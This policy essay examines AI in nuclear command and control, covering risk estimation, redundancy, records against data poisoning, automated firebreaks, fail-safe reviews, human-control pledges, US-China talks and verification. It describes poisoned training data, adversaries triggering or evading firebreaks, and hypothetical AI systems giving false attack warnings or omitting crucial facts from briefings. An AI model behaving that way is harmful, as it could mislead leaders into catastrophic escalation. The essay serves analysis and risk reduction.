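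Nobody could test directly for 1 in 10,000,000, since that would take 30 million clean years. Saltini and Pan would calculate it with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI produces false data about an attack | 0.1 a year |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
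| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 |
| The leader retaliates | 1 in 100 |
| **Accidental launch** | **1 in 10,000,000 a year** |

This configuration would just meet the limit. But false data that gets past the backup systems is likely to look convincing. If operators miss half of those cases, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 a year, 50 times the limit. Testing operators on ordinary errors would not reveal this higher risk.

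The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing designs than for certifying one. If removing the AI from a single step makes the estimated risk ten times lower, that is useful even if both estimates are rough. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak on human and organizational failures, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the usual promises guarantee.

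The biggest gap in estimates of failure risk is deliberate attack. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a part will fail, but the chance that an enemy corrupts it depends on what the enemy wants and knows. A low estimate of accident risk could also distract a government from intelligence errors that lead a president to order a strike on purpose.

### Independent sensors and models

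The table shows why independence matters. Dual phenomenology already applies it to sensors, and engineers could extend it to software by having separate teams build separate models.

Systems built by separate teams may still fail in the same cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. AI models might share even more failures, since their developers often use the same public data and would probably rely on the same few simulations of nuclear attack.

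Shared faults can also stay hidden for a long time. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still show no joint failure.

Adding a different kind of check should work better than adding a second copy of the same one. For example, a simple rule could block a neural network's report of 200 missiles if no satellite had detected a launch. Requiring both checks to agree also makes missing a real attack more likely. If two detectors each catch 99 percent of attacks and both must agree, together they catch about 98 percent.

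### Records, labels and a manual fallback

Records of data origin are meant to guard against data poisoning and outdated information. Developers would log where each dataset came from, who changed it and when, and store a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If they later found a poisoned source, they could identify the models trained on it and rebuild from an earlier copy. A date on every record might also help an analyst notice that a target file was ten years old.

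Records of where training data came from can't show that the data is true. If an attacker publishes 250 poisoned documents on an ordinary website, an accurate log will list the website but won't show that the documents are poisoned. Armed forces that buy commercial models also depend on what the maker recorded and is willing to share. The Federation's memo warns about poisoned data but doesn't recommend keeping such records. This seems like an oversight, since they are among the few defences that still help after a model has been trained on poisoned data.

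Shanahan proposes a disclosure label that would warn a president when generative AI had contributed to an assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists, similarly recommends separating human controls from "machine derived inputs" as the United States modernizes NC3. A plain label would soon become useless because nearly every report would carry it. A better label would mark which claims depend on a model and name the model. A reader could then see that three reports of the same missile launcher all came from one classifier.

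A manual fallback means that staff keep the equipment, procedures and skills to do the job without AI if the software breaks or they stop trusting it. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that staff whose skills had faded would panic when the software failed. The fallback does not help with an error that nobody notices. There may also be far too few staff to run it. If 20 people with AI have replaced 2,000, switching off the AI leaves only 20 to do the work. An enemy who knows this might cause a visible fault just to slow the other side down.

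### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, uses the term "firebreaks" for safeguards that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It is concerned partly because the Pentagon is deliberately joining systems together. The association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that the plan for the Pentagon's conventional command networks lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), "where appropriate", as a main line of effort.

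In July, the association's director, Kimball (2026), proposed in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that nuclear states build automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into advanced command systems. These would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. He said, for example, that AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that armed forces should not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.

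The first example is a missing wire and the second is a rule for planners, so neither is really an automated firebreak. The missing wire is probably the best safeguard, because an inspector can check it without statistics and no input can get through a connection that doesn't exist. But it only stops a machine from launching by itself, which governments already say they will prevent.

An automated firebreak would need a condition that triggers it. In the hypothetical clash between states A and B, the trouble began when A's cyber-defence software disabled a server in B that carried early-warning data. A firebreak could have held that action for human approval if the server had been on a list of B's nuclear-related computers. But B would be very reluctant to supply such a list because A could also use it to choose targets.

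So who would set the conditions? There are a few candidates, all with obvious problems:

- **The armed forces** know their own systems best, but they would be limiting weapons they want to use and could relax the conditions in a war.
- **The software companies** could build the firebreak but mostly don't understand nuclear operations.
- **Legislators** could require one but would struggle to keep up with the technology.
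- **Rival states** could agree on conditions together, and in September 2026 the Arms Control Association called for technical talks between them. They would have to do it without revealing too much about their networks.

Setting the threshold is difficult too. If the firebreak stops too many harmless actions, crews will want to switch it off, as some soldiers did with their chemical alarms in 1991. If an enemy learns what triggers the firebreak, it may set it off deliberately to freeze the other side's defences, or hide conventional forces behind systems that the firebreak protects. A sensible first version would have a short list of forbidden actions, such as an automated attack on a known early-warning satellite, and simple rules that engineers can check line by line.

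The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the association's ongoing work on this, a joint project with the network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners will draw up a menu of specific policies, try them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the same policies could work there. Starting with the United States is sensible, but a firebreak that suits American forces may be useless in a clash if the other side has none.

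### Two ways to review the system

The Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative have proposed rather different arrangements for checking whether these safeguards work.

| | Risk-assessment framework (Federation of American Scientists) | AI-informed fail-safe review (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM, using guidance written by defence and nuclear agencies | An independent body |
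| What it covers | Uses of AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of warheads, with tests for false output, misplaced trust and hostile attack | Nuclear weapons and related systems as a whole, including faults that have nothing to do with AI |
| When | As officials consider adding AI | Periodically |
| Who sees the result | The Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior defence and energy officials | In the American version, the defense secretary, who charters the committee |

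The framework is more detailed about AI. Its weakness is that STRATCOM would help write the guidance, apply it and then use the software. People who want a system to work are rarely the best judges of whether it does, and the memo doesn't name an outside reviewer who could object.

Fail-safe reviews are more independent. The U.S. Congress required one in its defence act for 2022, and according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the review committee has to look for ways to prevent unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use caused by a false warning. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that each state can also run its own review without negotiating with anyone. NTI now wants reviewers to question assumptions that AI may undermine, such as that systems behave mostly as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

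These reviews happen too rarely to keep up with AI models, which a company may replace several times in one year. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from a network of nuclear policy experts in the Asia-Pacific region, includes the final report of a 1992 American review. Congress ordered the next one in December 2021, almost thirty years later.

The two proposals would work better together. The framework's tests could run before each new use and after each major update, and an outside committee with the right clearances could review the whole system every few years, with access to the test results. To be useful, the committee's report would have to describe real weaknesses in NC3, so most of it would have to stay secret. But Congress's auditors published reports on NORAD's false alarms in the 1980s, which suggests that outsiders can criticise a warning system without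 exposing it.

### Wait, or go slowly?

All these safeguards rest on the assumption that AI will enter nuclear command. In 2023, Saltini called instead for all nine nuclear states to stop adding neural networks to critical NC3 systems until developers could explain the models' outputs and had dealt with their main weaknesses. Her proposal would still allow older rule-based software. She cited as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, during which scientists relied more on computer simulation and on experiments without nuclear explosions. She says this change in methods made it easier for the United States to support a treaty banning tests.

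The best argument for a moratorium comes from the arithmetic of testing. If nobody can show that a model is safe enough, the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to install it, because nobody can undo the mistake. Waiting may also have few drawbacks. Participants at the Federation's 2025 workshop heard that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, and that leaders could gain time for decisions in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle.

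The comparison with nuclear tests is limited because instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion but not a neural network inside a command post. The condition for ending the moratorium is also vague. Researchers may never be able to fully explain large neural networks, and a government could just as easily claim that it already can. A ban on neural networks in NC3 also wouldn't prevent their use in preparing the intelligence reports that leaders read. Saltini seems to have moved away from the proposal, since a year later she and Pan wrote that excluding certain types of AI could create a false sense of security.

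Supporters of staged adoption would start with uses where mistakes do little harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes this option but doesn't claim they all endorsed it. Armed forces would begin with maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verification and the search for software vulnerabilities. They would run special tests for nuclear uses, set up a system for reporting incidents and try to prevent "function creep", in which a tool approved for one job is gradually used for a more dangerous one. They would also rule out some uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, says states should avoid automated retaliatory launch.

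The strongest argument for this approach is that the present system is also dangerous, having produced false alarms for decades. If AI can find a flaw in the network before an enemy does, a state that refuses to look leaves the flaw in place. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits. Such benefits may get less attention than they deserve. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that a search for recent work on the subject found mostly negative views, although the search relied on a chatbot.

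Success in the early stages is poor evidence of success in the later ones. If a program predicts worn-out pumps accurately for five years, that shows only that it can predict pump wear. Each further step will look small, and in early 2025 the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American measure for deciding when to stop.

Suppose a maintenance program makes 10,000 predictions a year. If engineers check 3,000 typical ones, about four months' worth, and find no serious errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the program makes such errors less than once in 1,000 predictions. To be equally confident that a warning system raises a catastrophic false alarm less than once in 1,000 years, they would need 3,000 years of operation without one. Armed forces could therefore adopt AI where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to survive, and keep a moratorium on it elsewhere.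 That would rule out relying on a trained model alone to assess a missile warning or merge sensor data, but it would allow one to run beside the present system as long as nobody acted on its output.

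## Laws, agreements and political commitments

No treaty requires states to keep trained models out of missile warning, though a state that did so would feel safer if its rivals did the same. The existing rules are national pledges, a few statements by American and Chinese presidents, some non-binding UN and summit texts, and a handful of American laws and orders. Most protect the decision to launch, but few cover the information a leader would use to make it, where AI is more likely to do harm.

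### What seven states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
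| Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | The same, if the action is "critical" |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| China, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
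| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan, in a comment to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions |

The two missing states are North Korea and Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Suppose a language model leaves a crucial fact out of a briefing, as in the typhoon example, and a leader then orders a strike. Nobody has broken a promise under the Indian wording or the sentence China agreed with the United States, because a person made the decision. The British and French wording ought to cover the briefing, since it informed the decision. But that wording applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical.

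China's arms control white paper of November 2025 goes a little further by calling for human control of all relevant weapons systems, but a program that summarises intelligence isn't a weapons system. Pakistan has also endorsed the wider British and French wording, which appears in a 2024 summit text.

In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for all "critical" actions. The 2026 version replaces that phrase with "in all cases". The new wording may be stronger, because an official can no longer exclude a briefing by calling it uncritical. It may also be weaker, because one person somewhere between the sensor and the president might satisfy it.

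It is also unclear what the human in the loop has to do. The Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a person must select specific targets and authorise the attack. That makes sense for a weapon, but it doesn't specify whether a person using a briefing must read all the original reports, check a few of them or just approve the summary.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. A joint promise about "NC3" could therefore cover more in the United States than in China.

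Such wording could cover even Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system. Russia could plausibly say that human judgment plays a decisive role in it, because a senior official switches it on and officers in a bunker carry out the launch.

### Russia's objection

Russia doesn't want international agreements to use the phrase "meaningful human control". In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint and said that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed several terms that other states use to specify what this requires, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them.

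Su and colleagues find that states may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy.

But Jiang wants to define the term, while Russia wants to leave it out. Russia's own phrase, "decisive role," is at least as vague as any term on its list. Some of the terms it rejects describe properties that engineers can partly test, such as reliability, and an agreement without any of them could require very little.

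Su and colleagues suggest working out how human oversight would apply to particular nuclear functions. A rule for early warning might require a named officer to compare a missile warning with the raw data from a second sensor before the warning goes to the president. This rule wouldn't need the word "meaningful", and Russia's objection wouldn't apply to it.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, had no means of enforcement and covered only that decision. Getto (2026) claims in the opinion article *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the Trump administration later rolled the statement back. That seems overstated, since the administration repeated the American pledge in its May 2026 report.

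The next step came through trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of economic consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published an account of the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. (The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.)

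Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks (2026) compares to the 2024 sentence. This wording is broader but much less specific. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI dialogue.

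On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Economic officials can usefully discuss testing, but they are less well placed to discuss who checks a missile warning.

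Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise is broader, since it would cover even a drone choosing a single target. A government could keep the second by having a general approve a campaign and leaving each strike to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that Washington hasn't explained which promise it means.

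The evidence for the agreement, the widest promise yet made about military AI, is mostly a television interview with a finance minister. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

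The November dialogue was due on the 27th, a date both governments had confirmed, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it seems to have appeared by 28 November, so it is unclear whether it took place.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a summit in Shenzhen. Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

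### Red lines and an incident hotline

Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published more specific proposals before the September summit. Jiang wants the two governments to rule out letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants them to protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

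A red line around nuclear command would be better than another pledge about the launch decision, because it applies earlier, when the two sides might still avoid a crisis. But Sisson's version would still let a person order the same attack. The target country would lose the same warning data, and it might be more alarmed to learn that the attack was deliberate. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would be safer but harder to accept, since the same networks often carry conventional military traffic.

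Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts China would use such a line quickly. She points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An exchange between automated cyber defences could be over in minutes.

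Another problem with a hotline for AI incidents is that someone has to know that AI caused the incident. The American officers who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 presumably thought they were acting on ordinary intelligence, so they would have had no reason to call the hotline.

"Still under investigation" is probably the most useful of Jiang's three messages, because a duty officer could send it without knowing the cause. The two governments could agree on the text in advance and let that officer send it without asking anyone. It would gain a little time even if the Chinese leadership took days to decide on a proper reply. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis.

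### Votes and summits

Most of the multilateral texts are newer and weaker than the national pledges.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. On 1 December 2025, it passed resolution 80/23, which deals specifically with AI in nuclear command. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against.

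Resolution 80/23, as quoted by Kimball, urges nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that contain AI. Operationalizing that control would go further than the seven pledges, because a state would have to say how the control works. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and some of the states that would have to act on this one voted against it. In 2026 governments also held informal exchanges on military AI under Resolution 80/58, but Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive.

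The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits can discuss more of the relevant questions but have been losing support. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. About 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, which contains the broad wording covering all actions critical to informing a nuclear decision. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among them, but China wasn't. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

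A separate American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, has nearly 60 supporters. Its first draft in 2023 included the nuclear commitment, but Kimball notes that the current version leaves it out.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was another chance to turn the pledges into a common text, but it ended without consensus, like the two before it. Kimball says the five nuclear powers in the treaty insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The United States and Russia both restated their human-control pledges in their national reports to the conference. Even a unanimous text would have left out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which don't take part in the treaty.

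The most ambitious proposal is a treaty against "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that "meaningful human control is maintained". It appears in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), often called the Rome Declaration. The statement came from a July 2026 meeting at the Vatican, attended by more than 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, nuclear specialists and religious leaders, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

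A treaty with that wording would struggle, because every government would say its own integration was careful and Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". More practical parts of the declaration call on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, carry out fail-safe reviews, give leaders more time to decide and move away from launching on warning. More decision time would help whether a false alarm came from a neural network or a 46-cent chip, and states could agree on it without defining AI. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network as saying that the declaration's practical value "will depend on what follows".

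### What American law requires

The closest Congress has come to a law on nuclear AI is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that nuclear use must involve "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The words "in execution" limit that principle to carrying out the order. If a president ordered a launch because of a false AI warning, the principle would still be satisfied as long as people carried out the order.

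"Should not" is also weaker than a ban. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill, which Congress hasn't passed, to bar federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban would have been easier to enforce, because the Pentagon can't legally spend money that Congress has forbidden it to spend.

The other provisions mostly require the Pentagon to report on its own activities. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires it to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 adds regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the act for fiscal 2026 sets up a steering committee on advanced AI.

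The current version of the directive, number 3000.09, dates from 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't apply to software that only analyses intelligence or recommends targets, or to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover cyber-defence software like the program that started the invented clash between states A and B.

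Several bills are pending, including two that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026: the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, and a companion called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, describes them as meant to preserve human accountability and judgment and to protect people's skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Protecting skills is sensible, since a manual fallback is useless if nobody remembers how to do the job. Getto also mentions an oversight proposal from Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat in Congress.

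| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop pledge | The executive branch, but only politically | The president |
| Section 1638 | Sets a policy for the government without banning any system | Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon staff who develop and use autonomous weapons | The defense secretary |
| Reporting requirements | The Pentagon | Congress |
| The Kelly bills | Nobody, unless Congress passes them | |

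### When the supplier sets the limit

Because the law sets so few limits, a company's terms of use can be stricter than any the government has imposed on itself. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon on condition that nobody use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Getto reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from all military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

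Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law hasn't kept up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that existing laws govern what it may do, and that a private company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation. According to Getto, the Pentagon thought requiring human involvement would cause an unacceptable delay.

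The dispute also covered nuclear attack. In February 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that they could call and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to missile-defence uses. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon is reasonable to worry that a commander can't negotiate terms of use while a missile is in flight, and Anthropic is reasonable to worry that a permission for "any lawful purpose" sets few limits where few laws apply.

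The limits were also narrower than the argument over them might suggest. Claude's reported work on targets in the Iran war didn't count as use of a fully autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. Like most of the government pledges, the company's rule kept people in control of the final decision to use a weapon but allowed AI to influence the steps before it.

Supplier limits also depend on the supplier keeping its customer, and a government that dislikes one company's terms can go to another, such as xAI, which makes Grok. Getto concludes that the law should set the limits, not "unilateral decisions made by the Pentagon or by Silicon Valley". Both sides' arguments support this. If Congress had decided when a weapon may attack without human approval, the Pentagon wouldn't have faced a company's veto, and Anthropic wouldn't have had to write the rule into a contract.

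### Promises nobody can check

Sceptics say that promises about military software are worthless because rivals cannot verify them. Satellites can count missile silos, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy or hide. To inspect it, foreign experts would have to enter a nuclear command post, where they would learn information useful to an attacker. The next software update would then make their findings out of date. A state could also switch from a human in the loop to a human on the loop by changing a setting, with no difference visible from outside.

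A simple calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has secretly automated its retaliation. Suppose also that a state that hasn't done this would always promise that a human decides, and that a state that has would do so 90 percent of the time. Hearing the promise then lowers the rival's estimate only to about 18 percent (0.18 / 0.98).

Military agreements without inspections have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed the same year, worked much better because each navy could see for itself whether the other's ships were keeping their distance.

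States seem to keep unverified promises when cheating would be visible or would gain them little. The promise that a human will make the launch decision meets the second condition fairly well, because most leaders don't want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. A promise to keep AI out of intelligence and planning meets both conditions poorly, since AI offers large advantages there and outsiders couldn't see it being used. This may be why so many states have made the first promise and so few have made the second.

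War on the Rocks argues that this is the wrong standard. The new dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and easier to reach, so that neither starts a war by mistake. They aren't arms control, because they restrain nobody. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. The centres began handling computer incidents in 2013, and in 2016 Barack Obama used them to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

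Such measures can help even if neither side trusts the other. If a state announces an exercise and then holds it on the announced date and at the announced place, its rival can see that the notice was accurate without inspecting any software. The rival's prediction program also has one fewer unexplained event to flag as alarming. If the state departs from its usual practice, that is itself a warning.

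Advance notices and other transparency measures have limits. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew. A notice can also be false. In February 2022 Russia said the forces it had sent to Belarus were taking part in exercises, and some of them invaded Ukraine days later. States can also drop these measures easily. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

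Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. The reports would be selective, and some would be false. But to write one, a state would at least have to find out where it was using AI, and Shanahan thinks governments should already be mapping this.

Exchanging information about doctrine might help most where two automated systems could respond to each other's attacks. In the earlier example, side A answered each attack at 0.9 times its strength and side B at 1.5 times, so the attacks kept growing. If B had told A its setting, A could have worked out that the attacks would weaken only if A answered each one at less than two-thirds of its strength (1 ÷ 1.5).

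A couldn't verify what B told it. But B would also suffer from a runaway exchange, so it would have little reason to understate its setting. It would be more tempted to exaggerate, claiming a setting of 2 so that A would hold back further. If A believed this and set its own responses at 0.49, each round of attacks would be about 0.74 times as strong as the last, and the exchange would still die out.
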